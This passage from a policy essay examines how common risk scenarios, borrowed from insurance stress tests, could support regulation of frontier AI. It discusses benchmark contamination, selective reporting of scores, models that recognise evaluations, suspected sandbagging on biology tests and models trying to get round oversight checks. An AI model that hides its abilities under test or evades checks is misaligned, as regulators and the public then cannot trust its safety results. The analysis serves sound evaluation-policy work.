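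Lloyd's limits also give syndicates a reason to arrange their business around the listed events. If a compulsory scenario sends a hurricane through one city, a syndicate close to its limit there can stop insuring buildings in that city and insure similar ones 100 miles up the coast. Its reported loss falls, although the next hurricane may well hit the second city. The incentive alone does not show that syndicates do this, and moving some business elsewhere can also be good practice because it spreads the risk.

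The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority tried a format in May 2026 that makes such preparation harder. It released a series of shocks over three weeks, including a market downturn and a cyberattack affecting manufacturers, and insurers had to respond as they arrived. LMA describes the exercise as a "fire drill" that focused on firms' readiness rather than their models. The exercise probably shows more about how firms cope with surprise than about whose portfolio is riskier.

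Reliance on a few commercial models is better documented. *Terrorism Insurance Under TRIA, 2002–2020* (2018), a study of who would pay for truck bombs, sarin attacks and nuclear explosions in four American cities, took its loss estimates from one firm, Risk Management Solutions. The Federal Insurance Office likewise used a single tool to simulate cyberattacks on insurers' portfolios. For a ransomware worm that spreads through a common operating system, the tool projected no losses in a one-in-50-year event, $3.3bn in a one-in-100-year event and $49.2bn in a one-in-1,000-year event. The historical record of cyberattacks is too short to check the one-in-1,000-year estimate.

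Having many respondents doesn't protect against a shared error either. Hundreds of insurers can give the Treasury a nearly complete count of what they insure, but they all use the Treasury's assumption about when cloud services return. Under the Ashburn timetable, the average outage is 73.5 hours. If policies paid a fixed amount for each hour after the first 12, insurers would expect to pay for 61.5 hours on average. If every outage lasted twice as long, they would pay for 135 hours, so each insurer would have underestimated its loss by more than half.

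### Carpenter's proposal for AI

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a version of the Treasury exercise for catastrophic AI risk. The government would run it, and insurers would presumably respond, as they do now. The essay doesn't give developers a role in responding. It mentions an AI-triggered financial meltdown, a collapse of infrastructure, a biological weapon and a massive cyberattack, but doesn't set out a list of scenarios.

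The exercise is meant to estimate damage from events that have not happened, and to build a group of officials and insurers used to thinking about them. It would not set capital requirements or decide whether a company could release a model. The scenarios could be useful even without the estimates, because officials who work through a disaster in detail may notice a precaution they could take now. The terrorism programme costs the government only $4m to $7m a year to run.

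Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off other disasters, which would make it much harder to estimate than a plane crash in Virginia. They reply that many AI disasters would cause familiar kinds of damage, and that insuring terrorism also seemed hopeless in 2001 but is now a thriving business. However, the growth of terrorism insurance is better evidence for government support than for the scenario exercise. Insurers told the Treasury that the market depends on the government's promise to share losses, and the scenario questions began only in 2017, 15 years after the government made that promise.

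They also expect the exercise to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give little weight to implausible disasters. But underwriters would have to estimate likelihood to do that, and the Treasury does not ask them to, so a far-fetched scenario with enormous damage would produce an enormous loss estimate. Carpenter's earlier paper with other co-authors, *Dark Speculation*, proposes a better design, in which one team would write scenarios and independent underwriters would estimate how likely each was and how much it would cost. The two groups would then repeat the process, each learning from the other.

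#### Exposure and likelihood

*Dark Speculation* borrows a standard insurance model in which disasters arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size. If the two are independent, then

expected yearly loss = disasters per year × average loss per disaster

The Treasury's exercise estimates only the loss from one disaster. That is enough because the government wants to know who would pay, and an insurer doesn't make an attack on Ashburn more likely by selling policies there. A developer's model can make an attack more likely, so the developer also has to estimate how likely an attack is.

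Suppose a certain cyberattack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year, and insurers agree that it would cost $15bn. Developer A's model would raise the chance to 3 in 1,000, adding $30m of expected harm a year. Developer B's would raise it to 1.5 in 1,000, adding $7.5m. The insurers' estimate would be $15bn in both cases, and would be the same if neither model existed. It helps that AI disasters would cause familiar damage, but this also means that the exercise would measure how vulnerable society is to an attack, not how much AI adds to the danger.

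An AI regulator could still prescribe the insurers' figure as the harm per success in A and B's earlier formula and leave the developers to estimate the added chance of success.

The regulator would have to choose carefully which losses to include in the figure. WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread worldwide in 2017, caused an estimated $4bn of economic damage but only $60m of insured losses. A regulator that used the insured figure would have understated the harm by a factor of 67. The gap could be wider for AI, since *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) warns that insurers are pulling back from covering it. If insurers excluded AI-related losses from their policies, they would report smaller losses in an AI scenario even if the damage were the same. The Treasury avoided a similar problem in the Ashburn scenario by telling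 insurers to assume that exclusions for critical infrastructure did not apply.

#### Policy records and test results

Insurers can calculate the physical part of the Ashburn scenario from the addresses, sums insured and payrolls in their records, and an auditor could repeat the calculation. The Treasury also compares the premiums insurers report to it with those they report to state regulators. Carpenter and colleagues write that it checks the catastrophe estimates against state figures too, but the Federal Insurance Office's published comparison covers only premiums.

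The cyber part is harder to estimate because an insurer may not know which cloud provider each customer depends on or whether its backups would work. Two insurers with identical policies could therefore give quite different estimates. The cyber part accounts for most of the Ashburn total.

Developers would be in a still weaker position, because they have no register of the attacks their models would make possible, only tests of what a model did for particular testers under particular conditions. To estimate from those tests how much a model would raise an attacker's chance of success, a developer must judge whether real attackers would be more skilled or patient than the testers, and whether they would fail at a step the tests left out. The Treasury can tell every insurer to assume 50 per cent damage at 200 metres because the damage doesn't depend on who insured the building. But the added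 chance of success differs between models, and the assessment is supposed to measure that difference, so a regulator could not set the same figure for every developer.

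## What happens to AI tests once they are known

Developers have to test their own models to estimate the added chance of success. If they all used the same published scenario, developers and even the models could become familiar with its tests. Ordinary AI tests show how much such familiarity can distort results.

### Which part a developer can game

A scenario describes a situation, such as a criminal group that wants to extort a small company. It contains no questions or right answers, so testers need tasks to measure a model against it. For example, they might build 50 practice networks and count how many the model can break into.

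In the formula that Developers A and B used, the scenario sets the number of attempts and the harm per success, and only the added chance of success depends on the tasks. Knowing that the regulator assumes 300 attacks a year does not let a developer change that number, but a developer that knows the 50 networks can train its model with them in mind.

Developers can still guess the tasks from a detailed scenario. Developer A, for example, could guess from the scenario's deceptive emails what the testers would ask. A vaguer scenario reveals less, but two teams of testers may then write quite different tasks for it.

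Most of the evidence on gaming comes from tests of general ability, where companies want high scores. In tests of dangerous ability, companies want low scores, so leaked answers would hurt them by making their models look more dangerous than they are. Leaked answers would help companies in tests of safeguards, which a model passes by refusing.

### Test questions in the training data

Companies train their models on vast amounts of text, which can include test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways this can happen. A company may scrape the test's own files, or scrape blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. The exercises it uses to teach a model to follow instructions may include similar questions. Or it may deliberately add the test questions to raise the model's score. Only deliberate copying is gaming, but accidental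 inclusion also makes the test results unreliable.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured this in four base models, which have been trained on text but not yet trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test word for word, with the official answers, though neither was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and copied a spelling mistake.

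The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every question it had reproduced as wrong.

| Base model | Reported average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. It cut ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 to less than 4 per cent, which surely understates its programming ability. But the method also misses questions a model saw only in paraphrase. Nobody can tell from these figures which of the four models is best, and a regulator that relied on the reported averages would have had no warning of that.

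The same paper repeated an experiment on finished assistants, comparing their results on 89 programming tasks from a known benchmark with their results on slightly altered versions. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 84 to 68 per cent and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 76 to 63 per cent. The altered tasks may be harder, which would explain some of the drop. Kimi stayed ahead, but with a pass mark of 70 per cent, both models would have passed on the original tasks and failed on the altered ones.

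*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) warns that a benchmark unseen when written may be partly contaminated a few months later. *M-GATE* (2026), which describes a translation and grammar test, says researchers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but cannot undo it.

### Reporting the best result

A developer can also improve its published result without changing the model, by testing several times and publishing the result it prefers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. The study used about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

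"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that a few companies could enter several versions of a model privately on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and publish only the best score. Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. The paper found no private entries from academic laboratories.

To see how much this could help, the researchers entered one of their own models twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was probably luck. They also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097 with nine models in between, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

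The advantage grows with the number of attempts. Suppose a company enters several identical copies of a model, and each score has a normally distributed random error with standard deviation *s*. On average, the best of two copies will score 0.56*s* above the model's true rating, the best of ten 1.5*s*, and the best of 27 about 2*s*. If the margin of about 20 points is the usual 95 per cent interval, *s* is about 11, and entering 27 copies would gain the company roughly 22 points.

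Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena and says it had not used private testing before this study. That is a reason for some caution about the team's criticism of rivals, but the arithmetic is the same for every company.

A company would choose its lowest result from a danger test. Suppose Developer A runs the regulator's test five times and estimates that its model adds 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 percentage points to each attempt's chance of success. With 300 attempts a year and $50m of harm per success, the average result gives $300m of expected harm, which is over the $200m limit, but the lowest gives $180m, which would allow A to release the model.

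Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many private versions each provider can test at once, for example to three. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to register each test before running it and to report all the results. This rule would cost little, but the regulator would have trouble detecting unregistered tests on a company's own computers unless it controlled access to the tasks.

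### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. Developers and testers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and look for it partly in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, according to the news site Forkast. Evaluation awareness seems to have increased in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's November system card, the testing report that a developer publishes with a new model. The card lists more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

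The 41.1 per cent figure does not show that the model behaved better in those samples. It also has to be compared with the rate in normal use, because a model that suspected a test as often when serving real customers would not be good at telling tests from real use. On the other hand, a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and Mowshowitz believes that GPT-6 Astra often did this.

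OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and expanded the section on limitations six days later. The expanded section explains that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. That lack of failures is best weighed together with the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

Low scores are also harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, and Mowshowitz was concerned that it might have underperformed deliberately, though he had no evidence of this. A regulator using a score threshold for dangerous ability would have treated the lower scores as a sign of lower risk.

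Publishing even a broad scenario could make this problem worse. Hundreds of articles might discuss an official ransomware scenario, and developers would probably train later models on some of them. A model could then recognise a task as part of the official test even if the task had stayed secret. I think this is plausible, but it is a guess.

### Eight months of ARC-AGI-3

Tests also become outdated as models improve. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, launched it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50 per cent, according to Buntz (2026) in *Research & Development World*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that another model scored 7.8 per cent that summer. The September score comes from ARC Prize's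 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November score comes from ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

| 2026 | Model | Score on the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Summer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

Memorised answers probably explain little of this rise, because for its September result ARC Prize used tasks that it does not publish. Companies may have trained their models on similar games, which would make the scores less informative about how the models handle unfamiliar situations in general. But much of the rise must be real progress. Scores also rose quickly on the previous test in the series, where the winning score in the yearly competition went from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC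 Prize 2026*).

#### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup but 99.9 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The standard setup gives every company's model the same simple interface and leaves the model to decide what to write down for later. The adapted one preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI promoted the higher figure, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The company had earlier reported that two such settings, which it calls retained reasoning and compaction, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

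Both results are valid, and ARC Prize now reports both. It explains that the standard setup shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the adapted setup shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

A risk regulator would also need both the score under standard conditions and the score under the best setup. Standard conditions make results comparable, but an attacker would use whatever setup worked best, and the standard score alone would have made GPT-6 Astra look much less capable than it was. In a danger test, the developer would also have reason to promote the lower score.

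#### How often to revise a capability scenario

Suppose a regulator reviewed its capability scenarios every two years, about as often as the EU Code's lead drafters suggested reviewing the Code. If a scenario written in March 2026 assumed that AI could not find its way around an unfamiliar interactive environment, that assumption would have been wrong by September, 18 months before the next review.

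ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case, since its designers looked for something that people could do and AI could not. It also does not measure danger. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and goals and lack the complexity of the real world. Other abilities changed less in the same period. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found mixed changes in biological ability from earlier models, with no distinct jump.

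Because abilities change at different speeds, a fixed timetable for revising scenarios would suit few of them. A regulator could instead revise a capability scenario whenever any model passed an agreed score. The threat scenario around it could stay the same for longer, because criminals will keep extorting small companies whichever model they use.

Another option is to define the capability as "the best model available on the day of the assessment". That definition never goes out of date, but it makes this year's results hard to compare with last year's, because the assumed attacker has improved. A third is to follow the ransomware study, in which experts made estimates for five levels of AI ability. A regulator could then move up a level without starting again. This works until models pass the highest level, which ARC-AGI-3 suggests can happen within a year.

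### Keeping the tasks secret

The simplest protection is to publish the scenario and hide the tasks, much as the Federal Reserve used to publish the hypothetical recession for its bank stress tests and hide its models. *M-GATE* similarly publishes the ranking and some sample questions for its translation and grammar test but keeps the real questions private.

OpenAI has a biology test that uses another kind of secret material. According to the description quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), seven academics supplied 21 unpublished experimental results, and the model has to estimate how likely each experiment is to support a hypothesis. The model cannot have read the answers, but such material is scarce and stops being secret once the academics publish. A test of 21 items is also imprecise. If each answer were either right or wrong and a model got about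 half of them right, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way.

Keeping a test secret can also fail. Testing a model that runs on its developer's computers normally requires sending the tasks there. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even access-controlled tests can leak indirectly, for example when a company trains a new model on the output of an older one.

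The greatest drawback of secret tests is that outsiders cannot scrutinize them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of relying on evaluators who hide part or all of their method. If a regulator's secret tasks contain a wrong answer, or test chemistry that no attacker would need, the mistake affects every developer's result and outsiders cannot find it. A regulator could reduce this risk by letting a few independent experts inspect the tasks and by publishing those it no longer uses.

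### Changing the tasks

Replacing tasks regularly limits the damage from any leak, but someone has to write each new set and check its difficulty. ARC Prize tested its games on about 500 members of the public and paid $115 for a 90-minute session. If each person attended one session, the fees alone came to about $57,500. Experts in virology or computer security would charge far more.

A new set of tasks may also be easier or harder than the old one. If a model's score on dangerous tasks falls from 40 to 30 per cent, the model may be safer or the tasks may be harder. Testers can find out which by repeating some of the old secret tasks in each round, though reusing tasks makes them more likely to leak.

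Developers can learn a test's style even when its questions keep changing. Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask new questions every day, but Singh and colleagues found that training on past Arena data still helped. When such data made up 70 per cent of the extra training, a model's win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it gained little on other kinds of task. Changing the questions therefore protects better against memorised answers than against training narrowly for the test.

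### Bringing in outside testers

Outside testers can use tasks the developer has never seen, and they have less reason to report only the best result. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio tested several configurations, including one without biological safeguards, so it could measure the model's knowledge separately from its refusals.

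SecureBio found that an early configuration, with one layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused such requests throughout.

The outside test exposed a weakness before release, as intended. But the perfect result afterwards is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI knew by then what kind of request the model had failed to refuse. OpenAI may have fixed the general weakness or only its most visible part. Testers should hold back some tasks on the same subject, which could help show which of these happened.

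Outside testing does not by itself make developers' results comparable. If one organisation tests Developer A and another tests Developer B, the results may differ because the organisations test differently. A single organisation could test everyone, but its blind spots would then affect every developer's results. It would also need time with every new model, and 18 days is a long wait for a company racing a competitor.

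### Adding scenarios at random

A regulator could also add scenarios that developers do not know in advance. Suppose it keeps 20 and draws three at random after a developer has finished its model. A developer that has prepared properly for only ten of them will meet no unprepared scenario with a probability of

10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 ≈ 0.11

There is an 89 per cent chance that at least one draw will test something the developer neglected. To be confident of passing, the developer has to protect against the whole range of risks, which is what the regulator wants.

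Random draws make results harder to compare. If A faces an attack on a hospital and B faces one on a water company, the difference in their results partly reflects the draw. The regulator could use one draw for all the models released in the same quarter, but developers tested later might hear about it from those tested earlier. Companies would also find it hard to plan releases, and a company that failed might challenge the test in court, as the banking groups did with the Federal Reserve's stress tests.

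The random, unannounced scenarios would therefore work better as an addition to a common public one. Every developer would report a comparable result for the common scenario, and the regulator would use the random ones to check whether that result held more widely. A large gap would suggest narrow preparation, or at least give the regulator a reason to ask questions.

### Scenarios too dangerous to publish

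The scenario itself may have to stay confidential for biological and cyber risks. A threat scenario is useful to assessors when it describes the steps of an attack, which of them are hard, and where AI help would make the most difference. An attacker would want to know the same things. The US Treasury could publish the coordinates of its fictional explosion in Ashburn because insurers only needed to know what the blast would destroy, whereas an AI assessment has to examine how the attacker would succeed.

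A regulator can safely publish some parts of a scenario, such as general descriptions like those in Meta's framework. Publishing the attacker's education and budget, the baseline and the point at which an attack counts as successful reveals little about how to carry out the attack. These details also currently make developers' thresholds hard to compare.

Testers can sometimes replace the dangerous part of a test with a harmless substitute. In one test Turner describes, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Researchers could share such a test more widely, but someone still has to judge whether success with a harmless organism means the model could help with a dangerous one.

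Cyber scenarios may not need to stay secret for long. Once a software company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the update, a regulator can publish a task that used the flaw, and outsiders can check the old results. Regulators can't do the same with biology scenarios, because a method for making a pathogen stays dangerous.

If the steps and tasks were secret, the public could see that Developer A's model scored twice as high as Developer B's against the same kind of attacker. But it could not check whether the test covered the steps that matter most, or whether both scores were far too low. The regulator could compare the developers properly, but everyone else would have to trust it or the few outside experts it allowed to see the material.

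## Proposals for common AI risk scenarios and hazard scales

Most current proposals would have all frontier developers use something in common, usually safety standards or tests rather than a scenario. Standards and tests also depend on assumptions about who the attacker is and what AI adds, which someone still has to choose.

### A scale of hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned US policy paper, proposes a common hazard scale for AI models. It borrows the idea from the US Department of Energy, which sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which sets biosafety levels for laboratories. Scientists can work on an open bench at the lowest biosafety level but need a sealed laboratory at the highest.

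Federal agencies would define the AI levels and the safeguards each one requires. The agencies would include NIST, the US standards agency, as well as the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the companies and check that each model's safeguards matched its level. The paper gives the agencies six months to publish the scale but sets no timetable for revising it.

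Six months is ambitious, given that OFHEO took almost a decade to write its stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The agencies would also have to test the levels against real incidents, for example by asking whether the scale would have required safeguards strong enough to contain the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face. They could not test the highest levels this way, because no AI catastrophe has happened yet.

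Regulators who used a hazard scale instead of a reference scenario would still have to define most of a scenario. AI models have no measurable quantity equivalent to the amount of radioactive material in a building, so testers have to ask what a model would let a particular attacker do that the attacker could not do before. Each level of the scale therefore has to specify an attacker, a baseline and the point at which an attack counts as successful. Without these details, two examiners could put the same model at different levels, just as a model can be rated differently under OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds today.

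The scale does seem to avoid one difficult input, the number of attacks. But that number comes back if a level is to correspond to an acceptable amount of harm. In the formula that Developers A and B used, the highest acceptable added chance of success is

limit on yearly harm ÷ (attempts per year × harm per success)

With a limit of $200m, 300 attempts and $50m of harm per success, the boundary is 1.3 percentage points. If the true number of attempts is 3,000, the boundary should be 0.13 points. An official boundary of 1.3 points would look like a fact about AI models, even though it depends partly on a guess about how many attempts criminals will make. The agencies could reduce this problem by publishing the calculation behind each boundary.

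Steps in a scale also make small differences matter a lot. A model that adds 1.4 points would need much stronger safeguards than one that adds 1.2, even if the tests were not accurate enough to tell them apart.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would let the government block dangerous models and would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system.

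| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What binds developers | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before an advanced model's release | Government safety standards |

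As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three proposals prescribes a reference scenario. But each would create an office that could write one, and two would give that office strong reasons to do so.

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would in effect create a licence for advanced models. If two verification organisations assumed different attackers, one developer could get its licence on easier terms than another. A refusal would also be easier to defend in court if the regulator had judged every applicant against the same scenario.

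The SAFE AI Act would let the government require companies to specify limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to keep to them. Suppose a model completes 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks in January and its successor completes 30 per cent in July. Those figures show growth in capability only if the tasks and conditions have not changed. If each company chose its own tasks, a limit of ten percentage points every six months could be strict for one company and generous for another. A common capability scenario would make the limits comparable, but the regulator would have to keep the old tasks in use alongside any new ones to measure growth over time.

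The bill's sponsors call it adaptable (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and are still asking experts for comments on the text. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but object that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A scenario the regulator wrote on the first day could be badly out of date by then. The regulator would do better to choose the attacker and the target early and set the assumptions about AI shortly before the rules apply.

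The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its original July 2026 version called for uniform national standards for assessing catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under the revised version, a reference scenario would fit best as guidance that verification organisations could adopt.

Senators have also considered other approaches. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, set out six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Her framework looks to a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators wanted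 AI companies to have a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Courts usually decide what is reasonable after something has gone wrong, and a company that had followed an official scenario would probably cite it in its defence. The scenario could then become close to compulsory without any law requiring it, much as the high emissions scenario did for New Zealand's councils.

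### Frameworks without legislation

The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Until the White House publishes the framework, outsiders cannot check whether its assumptions are sensible.

Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. As with outside testers, using separate auditors won't make the results comparable, and a developer could look for an auditor who favours mild scenarios.

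China's common framework, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), updates versions published in 2024 and 2025. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, developed it with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework classifies risks as inherent in AI, arising from its applications, or secondary, and an appendix sets out principles for grading them. As with the EU's list of compulsory risks, assessors can still imagine very different attacks under the same heading.

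### What a regulator could build on

A regulator could draw on existing scenarios. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, presents two hypothetical attacks and nine predictions about how the first major one might happen. It also examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute. The predictions are specific enough to turn out wrong, so a regulator could check them and learn whose scenarios to trust, but only after the first major attack has happened.

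Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes, each with several levels: technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would choose the levels before testing a model, which would stop them from replacing a skilled gang with a lone amateur after seeing an alarming score. Zhang compares this to medical trials, in which researchers register their analysis in advance so that they can't change it to suit the results. Two developers could still choose different attackers.

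A regulator could also start from the Frontier Model Forum's survey of developers' thresholds. The thresholds vary too much to copy directly, but the survey could help the regulator see which assumptions it needs to settle.

The ransomware study and others from SaferAI are closer to a finished product. Jackson and colleagues compare this kind of scenario-based estimate with setting thresholds using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked uncertainties in which evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others.

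An invented example shows how such a network uses a test result. Assessors think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model can carry out the hardest step of an attack. A model with this ability would pass their test 90 per cent of the time. A model without it would still pass 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because the practice network has an easy way in. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability rises to

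(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43

A second developer starts from the same 20 per cent and its model also passes, but it assumes that a model without the ability would pass only 5 per cent of the time. It calculates a probability of 0.82 that its model has the ability, which is quite different from the first developer's conclusion. So if a regulator supplies the test tasks, it should also measure how often they give wrong results and provide every developer with the same error rates.

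Jackson and colleagues think progress will depend partly on institutions that can maintain and update risk models. They also recommend tiered disclosure, which would let a regulator publish a general scenario and share the sensitive parts with fewer people.

### Are the numbers good enough to fix?

Experts still disagree too much about some inputs for a regulator to rely on any single figure. In the ransomware study, language models' estimates of some quantities were up to 70 per cent below the human experts' estimates. Such gaps grow quickly when a formula multiplies the inputs. If two inputs are each 70 per cent lower, their product is about 11 times lower (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09).

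Suppose that two companies' figures typically differ by a factor of 10 for the number of attempts, 3 for the harm per success and 2 for the added chance of success. In the worst case, one company is higher on all three and its total is 60 times the other's. If the differences are unrelated, some will partly cancel out. The typical factor *F* between the totals then follows from the squares of the logarithms:

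(log *F*)² = (log 10)² + (log 3)² + (log 2)²

| What the regulator fixes | Typical factor between the two totals | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 60 |
| Attempts | 3.7 | 6 |
| Attempts and harm | 2 | 2 |

Fixing the number of attempts removes most of the disagreement, although the official figure could still be wrong by a factor of ten.

A regulator could therefore fix the uncertain quantities now to compare developers, but it should be much more cautious about using them to decide who passes. If a model passes at both 300 and 3,000 attempts, the regulator can be fairly comfortable with the uncertainty. If it passes at 300 but fails at 3,000, the decision depends on the actual number of attempts, which nobody knows, and the regulator has to decide openly how cautious to be.

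### A specimen scenario sheet

A regulator could put the shared assumptions on a single sheet and leave blanks for the developer to fill in. The example below covers extortion of large companies. It describes the attacker using Zhang's six attributes, and all its figures are invented.

| Entry | Specimen content | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Edition | First edition, for use during the next 12 months | Regulator |
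| Attacker | Moderate technical skill; some knowledge of company networks; about ten people; rented servers; $100,000; three months | Regulator |
| Target | A company with more than 1,000 employees and ordinary security | Regulator |
| Point of success | The company loses its main computer systems for at least a day | Regulator |
| Baseline | The same attackers without generative AI | Regulator |
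| Attempts per year at the baseline | 300, then again with 3,000 | Regulator |
| Chance of success at the baseline | 3 per cent | Regulator |
| Harm per success | $50m, including uninsured losses | Regulator |
| Access to the model | For example, a monitored paid service or a free download | Developer |
| Growth in attempts | How many times more attacks the model would lead to | Developer |
| Added chance of success | With and without the model's safeguards | Developer, using the regulator's tasks |
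| Evidence | Results of every test, including repeated ones | Developer |
| Own scenario | The most dangerous attack that this sheet leaves out | Developer |

The sheet contains nothing that would help a criminal. The tasks and the detailed steps of the attack would stay with the testers.

A and B's original formula assumed that AI affects only the chance of success. With the sheet, they can also count the extra attacks that a model encourages:

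added yearly harm = attempts × harm per success × [growth × (baseline chance + added chance) − baseline chance]

Developer A offers its model through a monitored service and expects 10 per cent more attacks, so its growth figure is 1.1. The model adds 2 percentage points to the chance of success. Developer B's model adds only 1 point, but anyone can download it, and B expects attacks to double. With 300 attempts at the baseline, the results are

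A: 300 × $50m × (1.1 × 0.05 − 0.03) = $375m

B: 300 × $50m × (2 × 0.04 − 0.03) = $750m

B's model now looks twice as dangerous as A's, whereas it looked half as dangerous under the simpler formula with 300 attempts. The sheet therefore shows the real difference that a fixed number of attacks would have hidden.

This makes the result depend heavily on the growth figure, which is hard to test and easy to lower. If B claimed that attacks would rise by only 10 per cent, its result would fall from $750m to $210m. The regulator could instead set a figure for each kind of access, such as 1.1 for monitored services and 2 for free downloads, and ask for evidence from any developer that wanted a lower one. Those figures would also be rough, but B could no longer choose whichever one suited it.

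Loss of control would need a different sheet, because there is no outside attacker and no record of attempts. That sheet would have to specify the model's circumstances, such as which computers it can reach, how long it works alone and who checks what it does. Developers could then report how often the model tried to get round those checks. Estimating the resulting harm is much harder than for ransomware, so starting with cybercrime would be sensible.

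### Could a first version last too long?

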